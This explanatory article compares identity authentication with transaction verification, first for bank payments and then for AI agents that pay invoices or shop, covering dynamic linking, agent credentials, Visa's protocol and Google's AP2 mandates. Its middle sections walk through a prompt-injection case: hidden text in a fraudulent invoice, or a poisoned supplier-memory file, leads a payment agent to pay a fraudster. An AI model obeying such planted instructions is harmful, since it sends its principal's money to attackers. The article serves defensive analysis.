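# Identity authentication and transaction verification for AI agents

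## What a bank checks when it checks the customer, and when it checks the payment

Banks use identity authentication and transaction verification as security checks for online payments. Identity authentication confirms that the party making a request is the one it claims to be. Transaction verification confirms that the principal (the person or organisation being acted for) approved the specific action requested, including its details. A bank can run either check without the other.

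The distinction has become important again because of AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through tools, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file. To use a system, an agent presents credentials, which are data the system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a key, a token or a passcode. An agent can present valid credentials and still request an action nobody wanted. Hardly anyone who works on the problem thinks identity alone is enough, and the current disagreement is about which check should decide whether an action goes ahead. Regulators have started to separate the questions too. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for agents in finance that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

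### A genuine login and a stolen payment

Suppose a customer wants to pay a builder £500. On her bank's website, she enters her password and a six-digit passcode from a small device that shows a new number every minute or so. The bank checks both and opens a session. She then submits the builder's account number and the amount. Malware in her browser replaces the builder's account number with a thief's before the form leaves her computer. When the bank returns a confirmation page, the malware puts the builder's details back on the screen. The bank pays the thief because it received a well-formed order, in a valid session, from a customer who had proved who she was.

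The login worked correctly. A one-time passcode would have stopped a thief trying to log in with the customer's stolen password, but this thief didn't need to log in because the customer did it for him.

Thefts of this kind were already being reported in 2009, when the security writer Bruce Schneier described one in *Hacking Two-Factor Authentication*. A company called Ferma lost money despite using just such a six-digit code. The thieves' malware submitted payments to the bank while the account holder was online. That malware created new payments, whereas the malware in the £500 example alters a payment the customer ordered, but the login protects against neither. Schneier's *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (2012) cites a BBC report about malware that sits between the user and the bank's site and changes both what the user types and what the user sees. Security engineers call this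 a man-in-the-browser attack.

### What each check establishes

The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996), a standard text, uses the term entity authentication for what banks do at login. It defines this as the process by which one party gains assurance, from evidence, of a second party's identity and that the second party is actually taking part at that moment. The assurance holds only for the instant at which the process completes, and the exchange typically carries no meaningful message apart from the claim to be a particular party. So in the £500 case the bank learned that its customer was present at, say, two minutes past ten, but nothing about a builder.

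In a typical exchange, the bank sends a random number, and the customer's device returns a value computed from that number and a secret that only the device and the bank hold. The number changes each time, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer. Van Oorschot (2021) warns in *Computer Security and the Internet* that if the parties authenticate only at the start of a session over a network, an attacker may hijack the session afterwards. To prevent this, both ends agree on a temporary key during login and use it to protect everything that follows, which van Oorschot likens to "keeping authentication alive". This is good practice, but it does not help the customer with the builder's bill. The malware sits inside the browser, at the customer's end of the protected channel, so the key protects the altered form as well as it would have protected the real one.

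Message authentication checks data, such as the message "pay £500 to this account". It establishes which party originated the message and that nobody has altered it since. The usual tools are a digital signature or a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key. Menezes and colleagues point out that message authentication by itself doesn't guarantee when the message was made. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* gives a banking example. Ann orders a transfer by encrypting the request with a signature key known only to her. Eve cannot produce such a request, but she can copy one by eavesdropping and submit it again, and a machine that checks only the signature will carry out the transfer twice. Including a value in the message that changes every time, such as a random number, a counter or a timestamp, prevents this.

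Cryptographers call message authentication with this kind of freshness added "transaction authentication", which is easily confused with transaction verification. Transaction authentication establishes that an order comes from whoever holds the key, is intact, and is not a repeat. Transaction verification also requires that the principal approved the order's details. If malware changes the payee before the customer's software signs the order, the signed order is authentic in the cryptographer's sense even though the customer never approved the payee.

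Authorisation is the decision that a party may perform a given kind of action. The US standards agency NIST defines it similarly, as checking that whoever requests an action or a service has approval for it. Authorisation usually depends on identity. In the simplest arrangement that Menezes and colleagues describe, each resource has a list of the identities allowed to use it, and a party that proves its identity gets the access the list allows. The customer is allowed to send £500 from her own account, so the thief's order passes this check as well. Of the checks described so far, only transaction verification would have caught the changed payee, and the bank in the example did not run it.

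### Schneier's argument of 2005

In March 2005, when American banks were starting to hand out passcode devices, Schneier argued in *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* that the devices solved the security problems of ten years earlier. Two-factor authentication means asking for a second kind of evidence on top of the password, usually something the customer carries. It works against thieves who eavesdrop or guess, but Schneier described two newer attacks that it does not stop. In one, a fake bank site collects the customer's password and passcode and passes them to the real site while the passcode is still good. In the other, a Trojan (malware hidden on the customer's computer) waits for the customer to log in and then adds payments of its own. Schneier granted that passcode devices work for logging in locally and within some corporate networks. He predicted that banks adopting them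 early might see a significant drop in fraud while attackers moved to easier targets, but that in the end the drop would be negligible.

That essay was mostly criticism, but a month later Schneier's *More on Two-Factor Authentication* argued that banks should authenticate the transaction instead of the individual. Banks that concentrate on the individual have to "defend against criminal tactics rather than the crime itself". The reasoning seems to be that thieves who are blocked from one method of fraud will switch to another, but every method ends in a payment, so a bank can check the payment without knowing how the thief got there. Schneier's model was the credit card. Shop clerks barely look at signatures, and people buy things over the phone without anyone verifying that the card exists. The card companies spend their security money on examining the transaction.

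Readers complained, with some justification, that the essay never explained what authenticating a transaction would involve. Schneier's *Fighting Fraudulent Transactions* gave the clearest answer in November 2006, when it endorsed monitoring systems that American banks were then installing. If a customer from Nebraska signs on from Romania, the bank's software adds points to a risk score, and above some threshold the bank takes action, such as telephoning the customer. The bank mostly judges for itself whether a payment looks normal, which is useful but requires it to guess what the customer wants. A £500 payment made mid-morning from the customer's own computer might look normal even if the customer didn't want it.

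A bank can instead ask the customer to confirm each payment. Several readers replied to Schneier that their banks, many of them European, already did this. By 2009 readers were describing text messages that gave the amount and the receiving account with a code, and handheld devices into which the customer typed the amount and account.

Schneier's argument was structural, with a few examples. As one reader objected at the time, he gave no fraud figures, so his argument can't show how much fraud a bank would avoid by moving money from identity authentication to transaction verification. Henning Makholm made a better objection in a comment on the 2012 post. He argued that a card payment is valid because the cardholder agrees to be liable for it, so the bank needs to know who that person is. Approval is worth something only if it comes from somebody entitled to give it. This seems right, and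 it means that transaction verification depends on identity authentication, though it doesn't follow that a successful login should be enough to send the money.

### Dynamic linking

The European Union wrote the customer's approval of each payment into law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets technical standards for "strong customer authentication", which combines different kinds of evidence, such as something the customer knows and something the customer has. Because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the regulation also requires the code that authenticates such a payment to be specific to its amount and payee. This requirement is called dynamic linking.

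Article 5 of the regulation, *Dynamic linking*, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. The provider may accept only a code that matches those original details, and any change to either one must invalidate the code. The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process, a requirement aimed at malware that changes what the payer sees.

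The regulation prescribes no formula. It mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other methods that use cryptographic keys. In one simple design the code is a keyed function of three things:

$$c = F_k(a, p, n)$$

Here $a$ is the amount, $p$ is the payee's account, $n$ is a number that the bank accepts only once, and $k$ is a secret key that the customer's device and the bank both hold. $F$ is a function, such as a message authentication code, whose output nobody can predict without $k$.

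The £500 payment goes differently if the customer has a handheld device with no connection to her browser. She keys in 500 and the builder's account number, $B$, and the device displays $F_k(500, B, n)$, which she copies into the bank's web page. The malware changes the payee to the thief's account, $T$, as before. The bank receives an order for £500 to $T$, computes $F_k(500, T, n)$, gets a different number from the one the customer typed, and refuses the payment. The malware cannot work out the right code for $T$ because it does not have the key. It could guess, but with a six-digit code each guess has about one chance in a million, and a bank can stop accepting guesses after the first few. It also cannot reuse the customer's code to pay the builder a second time, because the bank will not accept the same $n$ again.

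This works because the customer gave the builder's account number to the device directly. Many banks have instead sent the code by text message, in which case the malware changes the payee before the code is computed. The bank receives an order for £500 to $T$, computes the code for $T$, and sends the customer a message with the amount, the account $T$ and the code. If she copies the code into the web page without looking at the account number, it matches the bank's recomputation, because the bank never had $B$ to compare with. The customer therefore has to detect the change herself, whereas a machine detects it when she uses the handheld device.

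The rules give providers considerable choice in how they generate the authentication code and what it covers. The EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority to an industry group, confirms that the provider may generate the code at any stage before the payer's final authorisation, and that the payer's own device need not compute it. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* addresses handheld devices that accept only digits, which is a problem because an IBAN, the international form of an account number, often contains letters. It says the code may cover a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, so long as the provider still meets Article 5. This condition matters because a code computed over part of an account number will not by itself detect a switch to another account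 that shares that part, so the provider needs a further safeguard to ensure that the switch invalidates the code.

Even when the cryptography is flawless, a matching code does not prove that anyone read the payment details or that the payee is honest. Experiments are needed to find out how often people read the details. In a fraud the BBC reported in 2012, malware offered customers training in a new "upgraded security system" after they logged in to their bank's real site. One reader of Schneier's post explained how this could succeed at Barclays, where customers already had to key the amount and the recipient's reference number into a separate card reader. The customer would make a real payment, believing it was practice. Other readers were less sure which devices the affected banks used. Schneier had offered the story as one more reason to authenticate the transaction, but a reader pointed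 out that this would not have stopped the fraud, since the customer had authenticated the transaction. Deceiving the genuine customer into sending money is known as authorised push payment fraud, and a code tied to the amount and payee gives no protection against it if the customer believes the story.

Dynamic linking also does not reach every payment. The regulation covers firms as well as private individuals, but it lets providers skip strong customer authentication for some payments:

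- recurring payments to the same payee, once the payer has set them up or confirmed them with strong authentication
- low-value payments, and payments that the provider's real-time analysis rates as low-risk
- payments through dedicated corporate systems, where the authorities accept that those systems are secure enough

For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires a code specific to the total amount and the named payees, but does not mention how the total is divided among them. These standards may change because the EU is replacing the directive behind them. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the new payment rules on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

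### When an AI agent makes the payment

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the London defence and security institute RUSI, Arzu Abbasova describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent makes payments in the customer's place. A very small business lets the agent pay its routine invoices of less than £1,000 each. A fraudster emails the firm an invoice containing hidden instructions to pay into a different bank account. The agent follows them, and the money goes to the fraudster. The owner never clicked on a malicious link and never approved this particular payment.

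The technique is called prompt injection. An attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent acts against its principal's wishes. It works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. The hidden text might be white letters on a white page. The owner would open the invoice and see an ordinary bill from a familiar supplier, but software that extracts text from the file would also pick up the hidden line.

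Suppose the invoice is for £640, and take the bank's checks in turn. The agent presents its credential, which is genuine, so identity authentication succeeds. The order reaches the bank exactly as the agent sent it, so message authentication succeeds. The payment is for an invoice and is below £1,000, so it falls within the limit the owner set. Now suppose that the firm has also given the agent the key that produces payment codes. The agent computes $F_k(640, T, n)$ for the fraudster's account, the bank recomputes the same thing, and the codes match. (It is hard to see how this arrangement would make the payer aware of the amount and payee, as Article 5 requires, when the payer is the firm and nobody at the firm has seen either.)

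The browser malware changed the payee after the customer had chosen one, which dynamic linking is good at catching. The hidden text acts earlier, by changing which payee the agent chooses. Every later step then uses the same wrong account number, and the codes are valid.

A payment begins with the owner's intention to pay suppliers what the firm owes them, at the accounts those suppliers really hold. The written instruction, "settle routine invoices under £1,000", leaves out the part about the accounts because it seemed too obvious to write down. The agent may also have a stored memory, such as a file of supplier details that it keeps from one month to the next. If a fraudulent invoice gets the fraudster's account number into that file, the agent could pay next month's genuine invoice to the fraudster. The agent then reads its material, which is where the hidden text enters in Abbasova's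 case, and chooses an amount and a payee. In a larger set-up, one agent may read invoices and hand off "pay £640 to account $T$" to another that makes the payments and never sees the invoice. The last stage is execution, when the bank moves the money.

The table sets the checks against that path.

| Check | Links it covers | Result for the £640 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity authentication of the agent | Execution: which party is connected to the bank. Also the hand-off, if the agents authenticate each other | Passes |
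| Message authentication of the order | Hand-off and execution: whether anyone altered the order after an agent sent it | Passes |
| Authorisation | Written instruction against execution, for limits that somebody wrote down | Passes on the £1,000 limit. Fails if the limits include a list of approved accounts |
| Dynamic linking, with the agent holding the key | From the agent's choice to execution | Passes |
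| Transaction verification by the owner | From intention to execution, for the amount and payee only | Fails, if the owner notices the account number |

No check in the table directly examines the agent's memory, the invoice or the agent's reasoning. The owner's approval can make up for this because it compares what the owner wanted with what the bank is about to do, so it can catch an error from any step in between. But an owner who has to compare account numbers on every invoice is doing a fair part of the job that the agent was supposed to do.

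The owner could instead approve some limits in advance, in a form that a machine can check. Proposals for signed mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised, build on this idea. How much this helps depends on what authority the owner has delegated to the agent. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to select recipients. With the narrower authority, a list of approved accounts stops the £640 payment even if the hidden text has misled the agent. The list also stops a payment to an honest supplier who really has changed banks, so somebody at the firm has to find out which has happened.

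## The case for identifying the agent first

A list of approved accounts protects the small firm only if the bank knows who wrote it. A fraudster who could send the bank a new list, or sign orders with a key the bank believed was the owner's, would not need to hide text in an invoice. People who put identity first argue that a signed order gives a bank little assurance if the bank doesn't know whose key signed it.

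*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains internet identity standards, argues for identifying the agent first. A service has to decide whether this agent may perform this action, for this party, at this time, and authentication provides "the verifiable 'who' needed to answer that question". South gives the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting language models to outside tools, as an example of what happens without authentication. MCP allowed any program to register itself with a server and collect working credentials that could not be traced to anyone accountable for the program's behaviour.

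Identity also helps before and after the payment. Many systems log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so if the invoice agent uses the owner's password and a payment goes wrong, the bank's records show only that the owner paid. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution". If the agent has its own identity, the records can show which agent acted and for whom. The firm can also give the agent less authority than the owner has, and revoke its access without locking the owner out. A stable identity also lets a service recognise an agent it has dealt with before, so the agent can build a track record.

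This view has many supporters. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that urged unique credentials, limited authority and very fast revocation of access in filings to a NIST inquiry on agent security. Some of these companies sell identity services, so their support is unsurprising, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

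### From a key to a signed request

Current practice is often poor. People give an agent their own password or a long-lived API key, a string of characters that a service accepts from any program that presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it. People also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

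A better method starts by giving the agent its own identity. Inside a company, this can be a workload identity, which identifies a running program. SPIFFE is a standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE relies on attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running and where. It then gives the agent a short-lived cryptographic identity document and replaces it automatically, so no permanent secret is stored in a file for a thief to copy. But this depends on controlling the machines, and South notes that it doesn't extend naturally to an outside party, such as the firm's bank, that cannot see them.

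Next, the agent needs proof that somebody has delegated authority to it. OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access your account, provides this in the form of a token. South recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. A token for the invoice agent might contain:

- subject: the owner of the firm
- actor: the invoice agent
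- audience: the firm's bank
- scope: pay invoices under £1,000
- expiry: fifteen minutes from now

The server that issues the token signs it, so the agent cannot raise its own limit. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can still use it, however. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, addresses this by requiring the agent to prove that it also holds a particular private key.

If the invoice agent passes work to a second agent, the second should receive less authority than the first. The first agent can ask the server for a narrower token, or it can use a token format, such as Macaroons or Biscuits, that lets it add restrictions without contacting the server. South regards revocation in these chains as largely unsolved. An owner who cuts off the first agent cannot immediately revoke tokens that the agent has already passed on. South suggests credentials that work only for a fixed number of operations,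 which limits the damage if revocation comes late.

The agent then signs its requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method, under development at the internet standards body IETF, for agents that visit websites with which they have no prior relationship. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. In its simplest form, and leaving out a key identifier and a fixed label, the signature is

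$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_q(w, u, t_0, t_1)$$

Here $q$ is the private key, $w$ is the website, $u$ is the address where the operator publishes its keys, $t_0$ is when the signature was made, and $t_1$ is when it expires. Unlike a dynamic-linking code, this signature doesn't cover the amount or the payee. It doesn't cover the body of the request, where order details would usually be. Someone who obtained a signed request could therefore reuse its signature on a different request to the same website until the signature expired. The recommended maximum life is 24 hours. An agent can prevent a change to the body by also signing a digest, a short fingerprint of the content. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

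According to the draft, a valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anybody authorised the request. The draft also has no mechanism for revoking keys. An operator whose key has leaked can remove it from the address, but each website will keep accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays fresh for a day.

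### Registries and "know your agent"

A merchant can't decide whether to sell to an agent just by checking its key against a web address. Visa's solution is a directory of agents it has approved. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) starts from three questions for the merchant: is this a recognised agent, is it acting for a specific authenticated user, and does it carry valid instructions from that user to make the purchase?

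In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain how Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other businesses, can run the checks for a shop. Cloudflare finds the agent's key in Visa's directory, confirms that the signature has not expired, and rejects the request if it has recently seen the same one-time number. It then reads a tag that marks the request as browsing or paying, rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, and verifies the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay is built on the same foundation but uses Mastercard's own directory.

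Visa describes "transaction-specific authorization" as a benefit of its protocol, but this covers less than dynamic linking. Visa says the signature ties the agent to the merchant's site and to the operation, either browsing or payment. The protocol can also carry payment information, but according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide, the same private key signs both that information and the request. If so, an agent tricked into a bad purchase could also sign the payment information for it, and the signature would verify.

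Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that checking the signature "ensures the request, and thus the agent, is authentic, unaltered". This overstates what the check shows about the agent. The signature can show that nobody changed the signed parts of the request after the agent signed them, but somebody may still have changed what the agent was trying to do.

"Know your agent" schemes are named after banks' "know your customer" checks on new customers. Nilson Report's *Know Your Agent Pay Protocol Consortium* describes the card industry as moving towards an open standard that lets developers identify themselves, the platform their agent runs on and the users it represents. KYAPay, one of these protocols, combines verified identity claims and payment information in a single token. South explains that it is meant for agents buying from services where their users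 have no account. The agent can sign up and pay in one step. The verified identity gives the seller somebody to hold responsible, which matters when the seller has never dealt with the agent before.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), announced a working group on agent authentication on 28 April. Its first chairs were members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group will work out how users can securely delegate actions to agents and how to keep users' actions separate from agents' actions. A parallel group is developing payment specifications from Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed mandates, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. So even this authentication body isn't treating authentication as sufficient. In the same announcement, Jeff Malnick of 1Password, a password-manager company, described the hard problem as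 "binding human intent to agent action".

### What NIST has proposed

NIST has so far produced mostly a plan and a list of questions. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in which the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. It would cover ways to distinguish agents from people, control what they may do, link them to the users they act for and log their actions. OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP are among the candidate standards. The project would produce a practice guide based on examples built in the centre's laboratories.

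The suggested uses are office work, security operations and software development, all inside an organisation. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later rounds might cover public-facing agents or individuals' agents. Booth and colleagues chose to start where organisations have more control over the agents and can see more of what they do. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out the problem Visa is trying to solve, in which a shop deals with a stranger's shopping agent.

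The exclusion also protects the small firm less than it might appear to. The firm's own invoice agent would be in scope, and the fraudster sends only an invoice, so excluding untrusted agents would not block the invoice's hidden text.

Booth and colleagues do ask about prompt injection, including which controls can reduce its impact after it happens. They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which is the part of the plan most relevant to the £640 invoice. If a system recorded that the account number came from an emailed file rather than the firm's supplier records, it could treat the payment as riskier.

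The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on NIST's next steps. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has released a summary of the responses and is taking further comments on a rolling basis, but the practice guide is still to come.

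Fisher and Galluzzo's blog post, which draws on those responses, contains NIST's plainest statement of the identity-first view. It says agents should be "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers", with credentials and permissions tied to the user or system operating them. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a business has little or no control over their identity. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the business may be unable to tell the two apart.

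### When the credentials are sound and the instructions are not

The main objection is that a misled agent passes all these checks, just as it passed the bank's checks on its credential and its order. Suppose the small firm had followed the advice in full before the £640 invoice arrived. Its agent would have had a workload identity and a fifteen-minute token, and would have signed every request, including a digest of the body. The attestation would be correct, because the right software was running on the right machine. The digest would protect the request from tampering, but the request would already contain the fraudster's account number. A know-your-agent check would correctly identify the developer, the platform and the firm.

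Cybersecurity agencies similarly warn in their guidance that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs, according to Enterprise Security Tech. A reader of NIST's blog post put the objection more generally: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

Supporters of identity-first security know this and focus on limiting the damage. SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, compares prompt injection to attempts to fool face-recognition systems, whose designers expect such attacks and don't rely on any one control. If hidden text manipulates the agent's reasoning, capability limits still restrict what the agent can do, monitoring can flag unusual behaviour, and signatures trace each action to a responsible party. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly, permit only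 narrow actions and work only with the intended service, and says that the tools to issue them already exist. The blog post cautions against asking a person to approve everything, because people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

This reply is convincing when the attacker wants something outside the agent's job. An agent that only summarises invoices needs no authority to pay them, so an attacker can't use hidden text to make a payment with its credentials. Narrow credentials also help the invoice agent. The narrower token prevents it from sending £1,000 or more in a single payment, whereas with the owner's login it might have followed an instruction to empty the account.

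But the invoice agent's job is to send money, which is what the fraudster wants it to do. Cutting the token's lifetime from fifteen minutes to fifteen seconds wouldn't help, because the hidden text takes effect while the agent is doing its ordinary work with a fresh token. Short lifetimes help against a thief who copies a token to use later, but this fraudster never needs to see the token.

Limits on the number and size of payments cap the loss. If the firm receives 20 invoices a month, each for less than £1,000, it could issue credentials for 20 payments under that limit. The most it could lose would then be just under £20,000 a month, however many fraudulent invoices arrived. The firm could tighten the limits to match what it really owed, but no further without leaving suppliers unpaid. Even a credential valid for only one payment of exactly £640 would let the fraudster take £640.

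Revocation would protect next month's payments if somebody noticed the fraud. Attribution would help the firm work out what had happened, but the signatures lead to the firm's own agent, acting for the firm's owner, and the fraudster appears only as an account number. Monitoring might flag that account as new, but the system would then be examining the payment as well as the agent.

The limit that would stop this payment is the list of approved accounts, which the owner could write into the token. Identity specialists can fairly call this a narrow credential. NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than the usual broad categories. But the agent's identity is the same whether it pays the supplier or the fraudster. Comparing the payee in the order with the payees the owner approved is what would stop the fraud, and that comparison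 is part of transaction verification, with the approval given in advance. It works only if the owner got the account numbers from somewhere other than the invoice.

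## The case for verifying each transaction

The list of approved accounts is a simple case of a broader proposal. Each consequential action should come with proof of what the principal approved, and whoever carries out the action should check that proof, no matter who submits the request. The bank then only has to check whether the owner approved £640 to this account, not whether the invoice agent is honest or misled.

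Supporters of this view still need identity, because the proof has to carry a signature that traces back to the principal. Unlike the identity-first camp, they are willing to treat the agent as an untrusted messenger.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most developed version of the idea. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026, adding support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a payment should rest on "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning a signed record that the user can't later disown, rather than on a language model's interpretation of what the user wanted. A merchant may still choose to deal only with agents it trusts, but AP2 leaves that to other protocols. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to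 examine, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*.

### Five roles and a trusted display

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods and draws up the final bill.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
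- The merchant payment processor takes the payment on the merchant's behalf.
- The trusted surface is the display on which the user sees and approves what she is about to sign.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* expects a language model to run the shopping agent and permits one in the merchant, the credential provider and the processor, but forbids one in the trusted surface. Every check in the protocol must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of its work. A shop's product page could mislead a model that was summarising the purchase for the user or deciding whether $80 was close enough to $50, but it couldn't change the result of a numerical comparison.

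The trusted surface could be a bank's app, a phone's wallet, a browser, or a separate part of the shopping app. It shows the details, asks the user to authenticate (with a fingerprint, say), and signs. In one sample from the documentation, which asks the user to confirm an Adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150, the agent sends the display text and the records to be signed as separate items in one request. The surface therefore has to make sure that the two match, or the user could read one thing and sign another. Even when they match, the display helps only if the user reads it.

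A single company may play several or all of these roles. In one arrangement that AP2 allows, the company that supplies the agent also runs the display and holds the signing key, and the merchant accepts that company's word that the user approved. The supplier must keep the key where the agent can't reach it, because an agent that could use the key without the display could approve its own purchases. The merchant also has to know which suppliers to trust, which brings back part of the identity-first approach. Alternatively, an outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the user a credential that she can use to approve purchases by many different agents. The merchant then needs to trust only the issuer.

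### Tying the purchase to the payment

In AP2, each purchase needs two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the credential provider (such as a wallet company), the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The split protects privacy because the credential provider doesn't need to know what the user is buying.

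The split also creates an opening for an attacker, who might take a genuine payment mandate for $49 and attach it to some other $49 purchase. AP2 prevents this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters the text behind it. When the basket is final, the merchant writes out the items, prices and total, and signs the result. Call this signed checkout $C$. Its hash goes into both mandates:

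$$h = H(C)$$

$$M_c = \mathrm{Sign}_x(C, h) \qquad M_p = \mathrm{Sign}_x(h, p, a, i)$$

Here $M_c$ is the checkout mandate and $M_p$ is the payment mandate. $H$ is the hash function, $p$ is the payee, $a$ is the amount, $i$ is the payment instrument, and $x$ is the key that signs. (The real mandates also contain dates and other fields.)

If the agent swaps the camera in the basket for another at the same price, the merchant has to sign a new checkout, $C'$. The merchant computes $H(C')$, finds that it differs from the $h$ in the checkout mandate, and refuses. If a thief attaches the payment mandate to another purchase, the processor finds that the mandate's $h$ belongs to a different checkout. Dynamic linking ties an approval to an amount and a payee, and this hash also ties it to the contents of the basket.

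The credential provider sees $h$ but not the basket. It might try to work out the basket by hashing likely ones and looking for a match. To prevent this, AP2 requires the merchant's signature to include fresh randomness, so two identical baskets produce different hashes.

### With the user present, and without

If the user is present, she approves a closed mandate, which covers one finished purchase. The purchase runs as follows:

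1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent picks one of the user's payment methods and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the details to the user. She approves them, and the surface signs.
4. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent takes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
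6. The processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

This adds fairly little to ordinary online shopping. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout, in which the trusted surface communicates directly with the merchant, can often replace the whole procedure, because the user sees the final bill either way.

Signed limits matter more when the user is absent. Before the user leaves, the agent states its understanding of the task, and the user signs open mandates that set the limits. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it drafts closed mandates and signs them with its private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the corresponding open mandate. The agent must present both, and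 the merchant and the credential provider check that the purchase falls within the signed limits.

A verifier must reject any constraint it doesn't recognise, so nobody can evade a limit by finding a shop with old software. The verifier can also send an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

Whether an agent can buy something while the user is away depends largely on whether a machine can check what the user wants. One of the documentation's examples is "buy 2 tickets to this concert as soon as they become available", near the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Code can check the number of tickets and the price, but the protocol has no constraint for "near the main stage". The agent would have to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable ticket types, identified by catalogue number, before the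 tickets went on sale. A merchant that receives a vague request can insist that the user come back and confirm, but then the user has to be available.

Constraints on items are strict once somebody has written them. In another example, a user allows one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with the blue shoes and the socks passes. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one with shoes but no socks, because the quantities must match exactly. The basket also fails if the agent adds an extra item because of a shop's special offer.

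### One camera for no more than $50

Suppose a user wants a particular camera from a shop called Northgate Cameras, for no more than $50, and will be on a flight when the sale starts. Before she leaves, she signs two open mandates:

- The checkout mandate allows one camera, with catalogue number C-100, from Northgate Cameras.
- The payment mandate allows up to 5,000 US cents, payable to Northgate Cameras, and only for a purchase under that checkout mandate.

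The table shows what happens to four checkouts. In the last row, the user has signed open mandates with no constraints in them.

| Checkout | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at $49, payable to Northgate | Passes | Passes | The payment goes ahead |
| Camera at $80, payable to Northgate | Passes | Fails: 8,000 is more than 5,000 | No payment token |
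| Camera at $49, payable to somebody else | Fails if another shop is selling it and checks honestly | Fails: the payee is not on the list | No payment token |
| Any item, price and payee, with an empty constraint list | No limits to check | No limits to check | The payment can go ahead |

The checks establish only that the $49 purchase is within the limits. If Northgate also listed the camera at $39 and something on its site misled the agent into ignoring that listing, the $49 purchase would still pass.

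Northgate's own check doesn't catch the $80 price, because AP2 defines only two kinds of constraint for checkout mandates, and they cover merchants and items, not prices. The credential provider enforces the price limit and refuses to release a token. A misled agent might try to get around the limit by signing a payment mandate for $49 against the $80 checkout. The credential provider can't see the basket, so it might accept this mandate, but Northgate would receive a token for only $49 and would presumably not ship an $80 camera. If the price really has risen, the agent has to ask the user for a new approval.

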